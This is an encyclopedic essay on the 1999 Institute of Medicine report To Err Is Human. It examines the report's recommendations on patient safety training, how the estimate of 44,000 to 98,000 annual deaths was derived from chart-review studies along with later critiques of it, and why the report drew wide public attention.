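# To Err Is Human (1999) and the Teaching of Patient Safety

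## What the 1999 report said and what it asked of medical training

*To Err Is Human* is the Institute of Medicine's report on the injuries that medical care causes in the United States and ways to prevent them. The Institute released it on 29 November 1999, though the printed book is dated 2000. It is best known for its estimate that medical errors killed at least 44,000 and perhaps as many as 98,000 patients in American hospitals each year. The committee extrapolated this range from two studies of patient charts to all US hospital admissions. Even the lower figure exceeded the annual deaths from motor vehicle accidents (43,458), breast cancer (42,297) or AIDS (16,516). The committee estimated that preventable injuries cost the nation between $17 billion and $29 billion a year, including lost income and household work as well as medical bills.

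Patient safety means freedom from accidental injury due to medical care, and also the field that studies how to achieve it. Leape and Berwick (2005) write in *Five Years After To Err Is Human* that before the report appeared, people in health care understood the subject poorly and discussed it even less. Both men sat on the report's committee, so they were writing as insiders.

The National Academy of Sciences, a private society of scholars that advises the federal government under a charter from Congress, founded the Institute of Medicine in 1970 to examine health policy. The Institute could recommend changes but not impose them. In June 1998 it formed the Committee on Quality of Health Care in America to develop a strategy for substantially improving the quality of care over ten years. William Richardson, president of the W.K. Kellogg Foundation, chaired the 19-member committee. Its members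 included heads of hospital systems and health plans, a past president of the American Medical Association, and managers from Delta Air Lines and General Electric. Several were professors, but the membership list shows only one with a dean's post at a medical school, Joseph Scherger, associate dean for clinical affairs at the University of California at Irvine.

Richardson explained in the preface why the committee began with errors rather than other failings, such as unnecessary treatments or needed treatments that patients never get. Errors cause a great deal of harm, everyone agrees that they should not happen, the public readily understands them, and other industries had learned a good deal about preventing them.

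### Errors, injuries and negligence

The Institute of Medicine committee counted two kinds of failure as errors, a distinction it took from the psychologist James Reason. An error of execution is a failure to carry out a planned action as intended, as when a doctor means to write 1 mg and writes 10 mg. An error of planning is the use of a wrong plan to reach an aim, as when a doctor picks the wrong drug because the diagnosis is wrong. In chapter 3 the committee noted that it was dealing mainly with errors of execution and would leave the rest to later reports. That choice has some bearing on teaching, because medical schools already devote much of their time to diagnosis and the choice of treatment, and so to avoiding errors of planning.

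An adverse event is an injury caused by medical care and not by the patient's illness. The committee called it a preventable adverse event when an error led to the injury. In the committee's example, a patient has surgery, catches pneumonia afterwards and dies. The death is an adverse event whatever the cause of the infection. It was preventable if an analysis of the case shows that staff washed their hands or cleaned their instruments poorly. If the analysis finds no error, the patient had a difficult operation and recovery, and the adverse event was not preventable.

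The Institute of Medicine committee treated negligent adverse events as a subset of preventable ones, in which the care also fell below the standard reasonably expected of an average physician qualified to treat that patient. A preventable death is therefore not necessarily negligent, since average, well-qualified people also make errors. The committee added that incompetent or impaired staff may cause some negligent injuries, but that better systems of care could probably have prevented many negligent injuries too.

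Many errors harm nobody. A patient may tolerate a wrong dose, or a pharmacist may catch it first. The committee wanted hospitals to study these cases as well, because they expose weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. But the report's famous figure covers only deaths from preventable adverse events, which the committee often called deaths from medical errors. *What is an error?* (2000), a review of the medical, sociological and psychological literature, addressed this loose use of the term. It observed that definitions of error referred to failed processes without any link to later harm, and found that only a few studies had measured errors.

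### The case against blame

The report opens with three patients whose cases had reached the newspapers. Betsy Lehman, a health reporter for the *Boston Globe*, died of an overdose during chemotherapy. Surgeons amputated the wrong leg of Willie King. Ben Kolb, aged eight, died after a drug mix-up during minor surgery. The committee spent much of the report arguing that finding the person who made the error, though a natural response, does little to protect the next patient.

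Chapter 3 bases its argument on a distinction between active and latent errors. An active error happens at the point of contact with the patient, and its effects appear almost immediately. A latent error originates away from the patient, in equipment design, staffing, maintenance or management, and may go unnoticed for years. One of the committee's examples is a hospital that stocks its wards with full-strength drugs that are toxic unless diluted. A nurse who gives one undiluted commits the active error, but firing the nurse would not remove the drugs from the wards.

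The Institute of Medicine committee also argued that serious accidents usually require several faults to coincide. The same combination rarely recurs, so fixing the last step of the last accident may prevent very little. Investigators who know how a case ended tend to see one obvious cause and miss the others. Punishment also discourages reporting. In chapter 8, the committee cited studies in which staff typically reported fewer than five percent of known errors, and it attributed the underreporting to fear.

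The committee wrote that people must still be vigilant and answer for their actions, and it wanted licensing boards to act faster against the small number of dangerous practitioners. Much of its evidence came from outside medicine, including the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, chemical plants and aircraft carriers. The committee rejected the claim that health care is too unusual to learn from such places, but it conceded that a medical accident usually injures the patient and leaves the professional unhurt, whereas a pilot is aboard the plane that crashes. Medical accidents also harm one person at a time, which makes them easier to overlook.

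### Four lines of action and a target

The committee grouped its recommendations under four headings. The first was a national focus for safety, through a new federal center funded at $30 million to $35 million a year at the start and at least $100 million a year later. The second was reporting. Hospitals would have to report deaths and serious injuries to state governments, and voluntary, confidential systems would collect less serious cases. The third was higher standards from regulators, purchasers of care and professional groups. The fourth was safety systems inside hospitals and other care organizations, and the committee called this level the ultimate target of the other recommendations.

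Nine numbered recommendations follow from this plan. The table shows whom each one addresses and what it would have clinicians learn.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Training of clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 Center for Patient Safety | Congress | None |
| 5.1 Mandatory reporting | Congress, state governments | None |
| 5.2 Voluntary reporting | The new center | None |
| 6.1 Legal protection for safety data | Congress | None |
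| 7.1 Standards for care organizations | Regulators, accreditors, purchasers | None |
| 7.2 Standards for professionals | Licensing bodies, professional societies | A safety curriculum; re-examination on safety practices |
| 7.3 Safer drug names, labels and packaging | Food and Drug Administration | None |
| 8.1 Patient safety programs | Care organizations and their professionals | Team training, including simulation |
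| 8.2 Proven medication practices | Care organizations | None |

The committee also wrote that, given what was already known about the problem, it would be "irresponsible" to expect errors to fall by less than half within five years. According to the National Academies' press release, *Preventing Death and Injury From Medical Errors Requires Dramatic, System-Wide Changes* (1999), the know-how to prevent many of these mistakes already existed, so the task was largely to apply it. But nobody had a national count of errors from which to measure a fall. The committee acknowledged that it lacked a complete picture of how often errors occur, and the two main studies it relied on had counted injuries rather than errors. Five years later, Leape and Berwick found much more conversation about safety but little evidence of widespread improvement.

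### Who decides what American doctors learn

Most future physicians in the United States enter a four-year medical school after a first university degree. They spend roughly the first half studying basic and clinical science, then move through clerkships, supervised training in hospital specialties such as surgery or pediatrics. After graduation they enter a residency, paid training in one specialty that lasts from three to about seven years. Faculties and deans decide what a medical school teaches from week to week, within the standards of the Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME), which accredits MD programs. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) sets standards for residencies and accredits them. Both bodies can require programs to teach a subject, because losing accreditation would seriously harm a program. The Association of American Medical Colleges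 (AAMC), to which the schools and many teaching hospitals belong, can publish advice and bring deans together. It cannot order a school to teach anything, although it is one of the LCME's two sponsors.

None of the nine recommendations addresses medical schools, the LCME or the ACGME. The nearest is 7.2, in which the committee asked every professional society to set up a permanent safety committee, whose first job would be to draw up a patient safety curriculum and encourage training programs and certifying bodies to adopt it. A society of surgeons or cardiologists can write a curriculum but does not control a medical school's timetable, so the material would reach students only if an accreditor or a faculty chose to take it up. The other half of 7.2, on periodic re-examination, concerns doctors and nurses who are already licensed.

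In Recommendation 8.1, the committee wanted hospitals to train people in the teams they work in, especially in emergency departments, intensive care units and operating rooms, using methods from aviation's crew resource management (training in communication, leadership and shared decisions). Trainees would take part alongside experienced staff. Residents might well benefit, and perhaps students on clerkships, but the hospital would run the program for its own purposes.

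In discussing its recommendations in chapter 7, the Institute of Medicine committee went further and wrote that colleges of medicine, nursing, pharmacy and health administration should teach more patient safety in their curricula. It reported a widespread view that students should learn about patient safety early. It also outlined the content: teamwork, information technology, the measurement of quality, talking to patients about errors, and some background in cognitive psychology, systems theory and statistics. The passage draws on a one-day workshop in September 1999 with 14 leaders from medicine, nursing and pharmacy. One of them described a monitor meant to warn staff of trouble with a patient, which someone had switched off because it interfered with teaching.

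The same chapter has a short list of "high leverage" groups that could influence many institutions at once. It includes the ACGME, for its authority over training programs, and the AAMC, for its reach among medical schools. It omits the LCME, which had the most direct authority over what schools must cover. The committee asked the listed groups only to promote awareness of patient safety and to reinforce its importance consistently. It did not ask the ACGME to make patient safety a condition of accreditation.

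Chapter 8 contains the sharpest criticism of medical education in the two chapters. The committee credited medical training with instilling autonomy and personal responsibility, but argued that it had also produced a culture of hierarchy and a belief that mistakes should not be made, so doctors treat a mistake as a personal failure. They also train apart from the nurses and pharmacists they will later work with. The committee wrote that changing this would "almost surely" require changes in how health professionals train, and that new habits of communication would have to begin at least with residency and nursing training. It also wanted teaching institutions to help develop simulation for novices. These are substantial demands, but a dean who read only the executive summary would have missed most of them. The press release does not mention medical schools or curricula.

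The Institute of Medicine committee's strategy explains part of the gap. In chapter 1, the committee said outside pressure should make errors so damaging to a care organization's business and reputation that it has to act. It recognized that professional values matter and begin with training, but it chose to concentrate on policy and markets. Medical schools, unlike their teaching hospitals, face little of that pressure, because no insurer stops paying a school whose graduates make errors ten years later. Accreditation was the obvious substitute. In recommendation 7.1, the committee asked accreditors to require safety programs in hospitals, but it proposed nothing equivalent for schools.

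Even an immediate and complete reform of the medical curriculum could have done very little to halve errors within the report's five-year deadline. A student who entered medical school in the autumn of 2000 would have graduated in 2004 and been a few months into residency when the deadline arrived. The committee noted that clinical programs were already under pressure to fit in a growing range of topics, which would be an obstacle to any such reform, but it did not suggest what they should drop.

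## Record reviews and the estimate of 44,000 to 98,000 deaths

Both ends of the Institute of Medicine committee's range come from record reviews, in which clinicians read a sample of patient charts and judge whether care caused harm. The figure of 98,000 comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which covered New York hospitals in 1984, and the figure of 44,000 from a 1992 study of Colorado and Utah that used much the same method. Neither team mainly aimed to count preventable deaths. The New York investigators wanted to know about injuries that might lead to lawsuits, and deaths were a small subset of those.

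### The Harvard Medical Practice Study

In the mid-1980s American malpractice insurers raised their premiums steeply, and doctors spoke of a crisis. Critics of the courts thought that lawsuits compensated few injured patients and did little to deter poor care. Others defended the courts, but neither side had much data. Howard Hiatt of the Harvard School of Public Health led a team of doctors, lawyers, statisticians and economists who proposed to find out how many patients medical care injured, how often negligence caused the injury, and how much it would cost to compensate every injured patient without requiring proof of fault. New York State paid for most of the work.

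Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991), in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, counted an injury as an adverse event only if it lengthened the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. They drew 31,429 records from 51 randomly selected acute care hospitals to represent the 2,671,863 patients discharged from such hospitals in the state that year. They were able to review 30,195 of the records.

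Nurses and records analysts checked each chart for any of 18 warning signs. *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated* (Leape, 2000) reprints the list, which includes death, cardiac arrest, an unplanned return to the operating room, fever at discharge, an unusually long stay and letters suggesting a possible lawsuit. The reviewers found at least one sign in 7,817 charts. Physicians, nearly all of them board-certified internists or surgeons, then reviewed the flagged charts. Two physicians independently read each one and scored, on a six-point scale, their confidence that care had caused an injury. An average score of four or more counted as an adverse event. If the two disagreed about whether one had occurred, a supervising physician decided.

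The physicians found 1,133 adverse events that met the study's rules on timing. After weighting, Brennan and colleagues estimated that adverse events occurred in 3.7 percent of hospital stays (95 percent confidence interval, 3.2 to 4.2 percent), or 98,609 injuries across the state. The similarity to the later figure of 98,000 deaths nationwide is a coincidence. More than half of the injured patients recovered within a month, but 2.6 percent of the injuries caused permanent total disability and 13.6 percent ended in death. An estimated 13,451 people across the state died "at least in part" because of an adverse event. Negligence accounted for 27.6 percent of the injuries and 51.3 percent of the fatal ones.

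A companion paper, *The Nature of Adverse Events in Hospitalized Patients* (Leape, Brennan and colleagues, 1991), sorted the same 1,133 injuries by type. Nearly half followed an operation, and drug complications were the most common single type, at 19 percent. The physicians had also recorded whether a reasonably avoidable error could have caused each injury, and identified errors in 58 percent of the cases. The committee treated that 58 percent as the preventable share.

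### Colorado and Utah

New York in 1984 is a narrow base for a national figure, and other researchers had questioned whether it was typical. Thomas, Studdert and colleagues (2000), in *Incidence and Types of Adverse Events and Negligent Care*, repeated the record review for 1992 hospital stays in Colorado and Utah, with Brennan again among the investigators. *Costs of medical injuries in Utah and Colorado* (Thomas, Studdert and colleagues, 1999) gives the raw counts from that review, which detected 459 adverse events, 265 of them preventable, in 14,732 randomly selected discharges from 28 hospitals.

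The Institute of Medicine committee worked partly from a then-unpublished manuscript. The manuscript put the adverse event rate at 2.9 percent and the preventable share at 53 percent, both fairly close to the New York figures. (The raw counts give a preventable share of 58 percent; weighting may explain the gap.) But 6.6 percent of the injuries ended in death, less than half the New York figure.

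The committee suggested that health care might have changed in the intervening eight years, or that the states' patients and hospitals differed. *Institute of Medicine Report*, a response from The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer with an obvious interest in the subject, argues that one could just as plausibly infer a 55 percent fall in preventable deaths between 1984 and 1992. Chance is another possible explanation. If 6.6 percent of 459 injuries were fatal, the lower end of the national range rests on about 30 deaths, only some of them preventable, and chance alone could change a figure based on so few deaths a good deal.

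### From two studies to a national range

The committee applied each study's results to the 33.6 million admissions to US hospitals in 1997. Its notes cite hospital statistics and the studies but don't show the calculation. The obvious method is to multiply the admissions by the share with an adverse event, then by the share of those events that were preventable, then by the share that ended in death.

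| Step | New York, 1984 | Colorado and Utah, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| US admissions in 1997 | 33.6 million | 33.6 million |
| With an adverse event | 3.7% = 1,243,000 | 2.9% = 974,000 |
| Preventable | 58% = 721,000 | 53% = 516,000 |
| Fatal | 13.6% = 98,000 | 6.6% = 34,000 |
| Committee's published figure | 98,000 | 44,000 |

The New York rates reproduce the committee's upper figure of 98,000, but the Colorado and Utah rates give a total 10,000 below the lower figure of 44,000. This multiplication assumes that preventable injuries are fatal as often as unpreventable ones. That was probably untrue in Colorado and Utah, where about one in 11 negligent adverse events ended in death, compared with one in 15 of all adverse events. If about 8.5 percent of the preventable events were fatal, the total comes to 44,000. Perhaps the investigators gave the committee's staff the exact proportion, but a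 reader cannot tell from the report.

The assumption that error accounts for the same share of deaths as of injuries in general holds for New York. Leape wrote that negligent deaths made up 88 percent of the deaths that reviewers had attributed to error. Since 51.3 percent of the fatal adverse events involved negligence, error must have accounted for about 58 percent of them, which is also its share of injuries in general.

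The two ends of the range are separate estimates rather than the limits of a margin of error. Each has its own uncertainty, which the committee did not report. Brennan and colleagues gave the 13.6 percent death share a standard error of 1.7 points. That error alone would widen the 98,000 figure to a range of roughly 74,000 to 122,000. Doubts about the other rates, and about whether New York in 1984 could represent the whole country in 1997, would add to the uncertainty.

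Sox and Woloshin (2000), in *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, reviewed the studies that the committee had cited. They confirmed that adverse events occur in 2.9 to 3.7 percent of admissions. The claim that about half of these events are preventable had less clear support, because the original studies did not define a preventable adverse event and nobody had formally tested how reliably reviewers judged preventability. The count of preventable deaths had the weakest support, and they could not confirm it from the published literature.

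Harold Sox, who had chaired several Institute of Medicine committees, said in an interview for Relias Media's *Doubt cast on numbers quoted in IOM report* that the committee behind *To Err Is Human* should have published exactly how it calculated the numbers and what it had assumed. In another sign of haste, the opening summary of the report's chapter on errors swaps two rates, giving 2.9 percent for New York and 3.7 percent for Colorado and Utah. The chapter gives them correctly a few pages later.

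Leape later recalled the 98,000 figure as a last-minute extrapolation. By his account, Janet Corrigan, who directed the project's staff, took an older projection of more than 120,000 preventable deaths a year, based on the New York data, and adjusted it for the later fall in hospital admissions. Leape and Berwick (1999) had used the older figure in a journal article only two months before the report came out.

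Falling admissions explain only part of the difference. The older projection started from 180,000 deaths from adverse events nationwide. At New York rates, that implies about 36 million admissions, only 6 percent more than in 1997. The projection also counted 69 percent of adverse events as preventable, because a later analysis of the New York cases had added injuries that followed a departure from accepted practice. With 1997 admissions and the 69 percent share, the total would have been about 117,000. The rest of the drop to 98,000, almost 20,000 deaths, comes from using the 58 percent share, which was based on the same charts but did not count those added injuries as preventable.

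### Patients who might have died anyway

The New York findings drew little notice in 1991, and hardly anyone challenged them for nine years. That changed after the committee used them to estimate deaths nationwide. Leape, who had worked on the study and served on the committee, did most of the public defending of both.

In *JAMA* in July 2000, McDonald, Weiner and Hui argued that the committee had exaggerated the death toll, because many of the patients were so ill that they would have died without any error. They thought the right figure was the number of deaths among patients with an adverse event beyond those expected among equally sick patients. Their comparison group was all the patients in New York whose charts had shown a warning sign. They counted 1,069 deaths in the sample, which is about 14 percent of the roughly 7,800 flagged charts and almost the same as the 13.6 percent death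 rate among adverse events. On this comparison, errors would seem to have added almost no deaths.

Leape replied in the same issue that the comparison group was wrong. A risk factor, such as diabetes, makes a later bad outcome more likely, whereas the New York warning signs were evidence of bad outcomes that had already happened. Ten of the 18 were themselves adverse events. The group therefore left out many very sick patients whose treatment had gone smoothly. Death was also one of the signs, so dying in the hospital automatically put a patient in the comparison group. Leape argued that if the nurses had screened for death alone, the group's expected death rate would have been 100 percent, and no error could have raised it.

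This reply to the calculation is sound, but it does not settle how many patients would have lived. Leape conceded that the New York data could not be used to calculate the excess, because nobody had recorded which of the patients who died met other screening criteria. He also conceded that reviewers who know that a patient died are more likely to blame the care, which would inflate the count. He instead offered his own unpublished reading of the negligent deaths. In 14 percent, the patient was severely ill and the adverse event made the difference between survival and death. In the other 86 percent, the error was a major factor in the death, as when doctors left a patient with signs of an obstructed intestine untreated for more than 24 hours and the intestine ruptured.

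Leape also wrote that the study had excluded terminally ill patients, which is hard to reconcile with the original paper. Brennan and colleagues described a comatose patient with metastatic lung cancer whose lung collapsed while staff were inserting a catheter. The patient might otherwise have lived for a few more hours or days, but the reviewers still counted the death as the result of a medical injury. The committee's best-known comparison was with deaths in car accidents, but Brennan and colleagues had cautioned in 1991 that the deaths in their study were not directly comparable with these, in economic terms, because car accident victims are generally younger and healthier and the investigators had not asked the reviewers to estimate how much life each patient lost.

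Hayward and Hofer tried to measure directly how much life patients had lost. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, doctors reviewed 111 deaths from 1995 and 1996 at seven Veterans Administration hospitals. They judged that with optimal care, 22.7 percent of the patients could have survived, 6 percent probably would have survived, and 0.5 percent probably would have lived three more months in good condition. Several reviewers read some of the charts, and they disagreed so much that Hayward and Hofer described preventability as "in the eye of the reviewer." Newspapers used the percentages to calculate a national total of 5,000 to 15,000 deaths.

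Leape (2001), in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, called the aim of the study ethically indefensible, arguing that an error matters just as much when the patient has little time left. He also thought the three-month figure was irrelevant to safety, because the purpose of studying an accident is to protect the next patient. These are good reasons for hospitals to investigate such cases, but they don't affect whether 98,000 is the right number for a committee to compare with deaths from breast cancer.

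Leape's objections to the method are stronger. The patients were elderly veterans, only 62 of them had more than one reviewer, and the 6 percent represented just seven people. The reviewers also worked after the 1999 report had made the subject sensitive for doctors, so some may have wanted to find fewer errors. Leape then noted that 6 percent was close to the 8 percent of hospital deaths judged preventable in New York, and suggested that newspapers should have reported a confirmation. That is partly fair, because 6 percent of the roughly 715,000 hospital deaths a year assumed in more recent work would be about 43,000, near the bottom of the committee's range and well above what the newspapers printed.

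### Whether the reviewers judged error at all

Brennan's criticism was the most awkward for the committee because he was first author of the main New York paper and an investigator in the Colorado and Utah study. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2000, he wrote that neither study had asked the physicians who read the charts whether errors had caused the injuries. If he was right, the committee had no basis for calling any of the deaths preventable.

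Richardson, Bisgard and Berwick (2000), three members of the committee, replied by quoting the 1991 companion paper, of which Brennan was the second author. It states that reviewers indicated whether a "reasonably avoidable error" could have caused each adverse event. The three members added that the team in Colorado and Utah had used similar methods. The 1991 text shows that Brennan was wrong, at least about New York.

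Brennan's stronger objection concerned how reviewers judged preventability. ACSH, an advocacy group hostile to the patient safety campaign, quoted a passage in which he wrote that the investigators "agreed among ourselves" about which events to classify as preventable. He also wrote that he had "cautioned against drawing conclusions about the numbers of deaths in these studies." The companion paper supports some of his concern. Reviewers were asked whether an error *could* have caused the injury, and Leape and colleagues acknowledged that the physicians used their own criteria for what counted as an error, so two careful doctors might easily have applied different ones.

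To test how well reviewers agreed, a second team reviewed the flagged charts from two of the New York hospitals again. Brennan and colleagues reported the results with kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. It is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The table gives the counts for the 318 charts.

| Judgment | Both teams found it | Only one team found it | Neither found it | Raw agreement | Kappa |
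|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse event | 35 | 34 | 249 | 89% | 0.61 |
| Negligence | 4 | 21 | 293 | 93% | 0.24 |

The raw agreement on negligence is high only because most charts contained none. The teams agreed on four of the 25 charts in which at least one team saw negligence. The test did not directly cover error or preventability, the judgments the committee needed, and nobody has shown that those were any more consistent.

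Brennan and colleagues took some reassurance from the similar totals. One team counted 48 adverse events and the other 56, so the overall rate hardly depended on which team read the records, even though the teams often picked different patients. The Doctors Company compared this to accepting the conviction of innocent people as long as the number of convictions matches the crime rate. The comparison is unfair because nobody uses a survey to punish individuals, and errors in both directions can cancel out. However, they cancel only if reviewers are as likely to miss an event as to record one that didn't happen. Two teams with the same bias would reach similar totals that were both wrong.

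Thomas, Lipsitz and Studdert later compared three sets of reviews of charts from Colorado and Utah. The kappa for agreement between reviewers was about 0.40 for adverse events and between 0.19 and 0.23 for negligent ones. They also found that the rates varied substantially with how many reviewers had to agree and how confident they had to be. A researcher who counts every case that one reviewer suspects will therefore report far more harm than one who requires a firm consensus on the same charts.

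### Later totals

More recent estimates range from about 22,000 deaths a year to more than 400,000. Most of the difference comes from the starting points the studies use for their counts, rather than from changes in hospital safety.

| Estimate | Starting point | US deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine | Injuries among all admissions | 44,000 to 98,000 |
| James (2013) | Injuries found with a list of triggers | 210,000 to more than 400,000 |
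| Makary and Daniel (2016) | Death rates from several earlier studies | About 251,000 |
| Rodwin and colleagues (2020) | Patients who died in the hospital | About 22,000 |

*A new, evidence-based estimate of patient harms associated with hospital care* (James, 2013) combined four studies published between 2008 and 2011. Most of the reviewers in those studies had used the Global Trigger Tool, which directs them to clues such as an order to stop a drug or an abnormal laboratory result. A physician must then confirm that harm occurred and grade it. A weighted average of the four studies gave 210,000 deaths a year from preventable harm, which James treated as a lower limit. His higher figure, more than 400,000, allows for harm that the tool misses or that staff never write down.

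Makary and Daniel (2016), in *Medical error*, likewise took death rates from earlier studies and extrapolated them to the whole country. Their result would make medical error the third leading cause of death in the United States, behind heart disease and cancer. They did not do a formal meta-analysis, and the studies they drew on used different methods.

Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, objected that combining rates in this way ignores the standard rules for pooling studies and the uncertainty of the extrapolation. None of the underlying trigger studies contained more than 14 of the deaths in question, and their investigators could not clearly establish that the adverse event had contributed to the death. Critically ill patients undergo more procedures and receive more drugs, so they suffer more adverse events. They also die more often, so a count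 of every death that follows a preventable injury will include some deaths caused purely by illness.

Rodwin and colleagues (2020), in *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients*, searched for studies in which physicians had reviewed the records of adults who died in the hospital and judged whether each death was preventable. Eight studies, covering 12,503 deaths, had used consecutive or random cases. Their pooled preventable share was 3.1 percent (confidence interval 2.2 to 4.1 percent), which corresponds to about 22,165 deaths a year in the United States. Two of the studies also reported separate results for patients whom reviewers expected to live for more than three months. For these patients, the share was between 0.5 and 1.0 percent, or about 7,150 deaths a year.

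Rodwin's total has the strongest evidence of these, since reviewers examined thousands of deaths rather than a few dozen and judged whether each was preventable. It still depends on the same kind of chart-based judgment as the others. It covers only adults who died in the hospital, so it misses patients who go home and die of a delayed diagnosis. It is also based on the share of deaths judged preventable in a particular set of hospitals, many years after the New York study, so the difference between it and the committee's higher estimate may partly reflect better care. The size of that effect is unknown because no one has repeated a single method on national samples across the whole period.

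Newer work has focused on harm in general. Bates and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care*, reviewed 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. They found at least one adverse event in 23.6 percent of admissions, more than six times the New York rate, although they included much milder injuries and used triggers to search the records. Reviewers judged about a quarter of the 978 events preventable. Serious preventable events occurred in 1.0 percent of admissions. Seven patients died after an adverse event, and the reviewers considered the event preventable in only one case. The study is strong evidence that hospitals still injure many people, but one preventable death is too few to support an estimate of deaths nationally.

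### What a chart can establish

To count an injury, a reviewer only has to decide that it happened and that care caused it. Charts are fairly good evidence for this, because a perforated bowel or an infected wound usually leaves a record, and reviewers in New York reached moderate to good agreement. To count a preventable death, a reviewer must also decide that a reasonable alternative existed and that the patient would otherwise have lived. The judgment about survival is harder to make from a chart, which can't record what would have happened under different care. Deaths are also much rarer than injuries, so a sample large enough to measure the injury rate within a fraction of a percentage point may contain too few deaths to give a reliable rate of preventable death.

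Leape maintained that record reviews produce a lower bound, since staff leave many errors out of the chart and reviewers are unlikely to find injuries that never occurred. He is probably right about injuries. The Institute of Medicine committee cited a study that used other sources as well as charts, in which 17.7 percent of 1,047 patients at a teaching hospital had a serious adverse event. That study used a different definition, which counted inappropriate decisions, but the gap between its rate and those from record reviews is very wide. One of Leape's supporting arguments is weaker. He pointed out that the New York team had excluded injuries discovered in a later hospital stay, about 6 percent of the total, but the team did so deliberately, because it had already included injuries from earlier stays to make up for them.

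The argument for a lower bound does not apply to deaths. A reviewer who correctly identifies an injury can still overstate the death toll by assuming that a dying patient would have recovered, and missing records do not correct that error. The evidence does not justify the committee's claim that "at least" 44,000 people died each year. "Whether the correct number is 44,000 or 4,400, it's too high," Sox told Relias Media. He did not think that the dispute should weaken the case for reform.

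Charts are also a poor guide to the causes of errors, and this matters more for teaching than the death toll does. Leape and colleagues gave the example of a doctor who fails to diagnose an ectopic pregnancy. The doctor may never have thought of it, or may have thought it unlikely and not pursued it. The doctor may have ordered a test that could not be done because the machine was broken, or the laboratory may have done the test and never sent back the result. All of these can leave the same gap in the record. When the New York reviewers classified errors, they put 35 percent under the performance of a procedure or operation and only 2.4 percent under system failures and other causes. The charts behind the committee's estimate mostly recorded what individual doctors had done, so they lent little support to its argument about faulty systems.

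## Why the report drew attention that earlier studies did not

The New York results were published in 1991, more than eight years before the Institute of Medicine committee used them. Leape remembers that the investigators were disappointed by how few people responded. Two weeks after the report came out, Kaplan (1999), in *Medical Mistakes Study Old News at Harvard*, found that its headline figure had hardly shocked health officials and hospital staff at Harvard, where much of the research began. Redhead (2003), in *Patient Safety*, told members of Congress that medical researchers knew the published estimates but the public did not.

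Leape had tried to reach more doctors in December 1994 with an article in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association (AMA). He compared the death toll to two jumbo jets crashing every three days. George Lundberg, the journal's editor, wanted the profession to read the article but feared for his job if newspapers picked it up. He put it in the issue before Christmas, when he hoped reporters would be paying little attention. A public radio reporter in Boston noticed it anyway, and the *Washington Post* and then other national outlets followed. Lundberg got hate mail and survived a campaign to remove him. Millenson (2002) recounts this episode in *Pushing the profession* and argues that decades of such findings in medical journals had almost no effect on how doctors practiced.

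By early 1995 a leading journal and the national news had already reported the death toll, along with a memorable comparison, but safety had not become a political issue. The evidence barely changed over the next five years, so the report must have drawn attention because of how the committee presented that evidence, or because of what had happened in the meantime.

### A victim, a villain and a solution

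When the Institute invited Leape to join the committee in July 1998, he hesitated. He had served on several of its committees and thought that few of their reports, which he called "shelf research," had much impact. The organizers had reason to share that worry. An advisory commission appointed by President Clinton had just published a critical report on health care quality, and it had led to little action apart from some new rights for patients. Janet Corrigan, who had run the commission's staff, became director of the Institute's project.

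The Institute hired a public relations firm and held a one-day workshop where print and broadcast journalists advised it on how to make the report compelling, according to Michael Millenson in *December 1994*. Millenson, a former health reporter for the *Chicago Tribune*, drew on a 2015 symposium where the people behind the report looked back on it. The journalists told the Institute to say "medical error" instead of "quality," a word that Ford was using in its advertising. They also wanted victims, villains, and solutions that somebody could act on. Robert Blendon, who studies public opinion at Harvard, gave the committee similar advice in April 1999. Leape recalled Blendon saying that the best way to influence the public was to combine a personal case of harm with a villain and a solution.

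Safety suited this formula better than the rest of the committee's subject did. The committee was preparing two reports, one on safety for a broad audience and one on the quality of care for professionals, and decided to publish the safety report first. Richardson's preface gives the public reasons for that order. Leape adds a tactical reason, which was that doctors had become defensive about efforts to improve quality and typically replied that their own patients were different. The organizers hoped to win some of them over by criticizing defective systems rather than individual doctors.

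The report opened with Betsy Lehman, Willie King and Ben Kolb, patients already familiar from the press. The committee held the health care system responsible, consistent with its argument against blaming individuals. This was risky, because a reader who learns that an error killed someone will usually want to know who made it.

Accounts differ on who funded the report. Leape remembers a $2 million grant from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation for the committee's work as a whole, and further money from the Institute. Kenneth Shine, then the Institute's president, told the 2015 symposium that nobody would pay for a report on medical error because it would undermine patients' confidence in their doctors and hospitals. He said the Institute had saved money from its endowment for three years. When the National Academies announced the report, they named only the National Research Council and the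 Commonwealth Fund as funders. The three accounts may refer to different parts of the project, but Shine's suggests that the subject was still unwelcome in the late 1990s, even among organizations that paid for health care research.

### A broken embargo

The Institute planned to release the report on Wednesday, 1 December 1999, and gave selected journalists advance copies on condition that they hold their stories until then. On the afternoon of Monday, 29 November, a television network decided to run the story that evening. Its competitors found out and prepared to do the same. The Institute released the report at once and called Leape and Berwick to Washington, where each gave interviews to two networks. According to Hopkins Medicine's *Catch and Correct* (2020), two popular evening newscasts made the report their top story, and the news reached more than 100 million people within a week.

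The report drew attention partly by luck. Millenson says it came out on a slow news day, when there was no new Clinton scandal and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's long-ailing president, had not died. But luck can't be the whole explanation, because the report held the public's attention even after large protests against the World Trade Organization began in Seattle the next day.

The best evidence on public attention is the Kaiser Family Foundation's *The Kaiser/Harvard Health News Index* (1999), which surveyed 1,515 adults between 3 and 13 December. Fifty-one percent said they had closely followed news of the report, while 56 percent said so of the controversy in Seattle and 73 percent of the crash of EgyptAir flight 990 a month earlier. The report was the most closely followed health policy story of the year.

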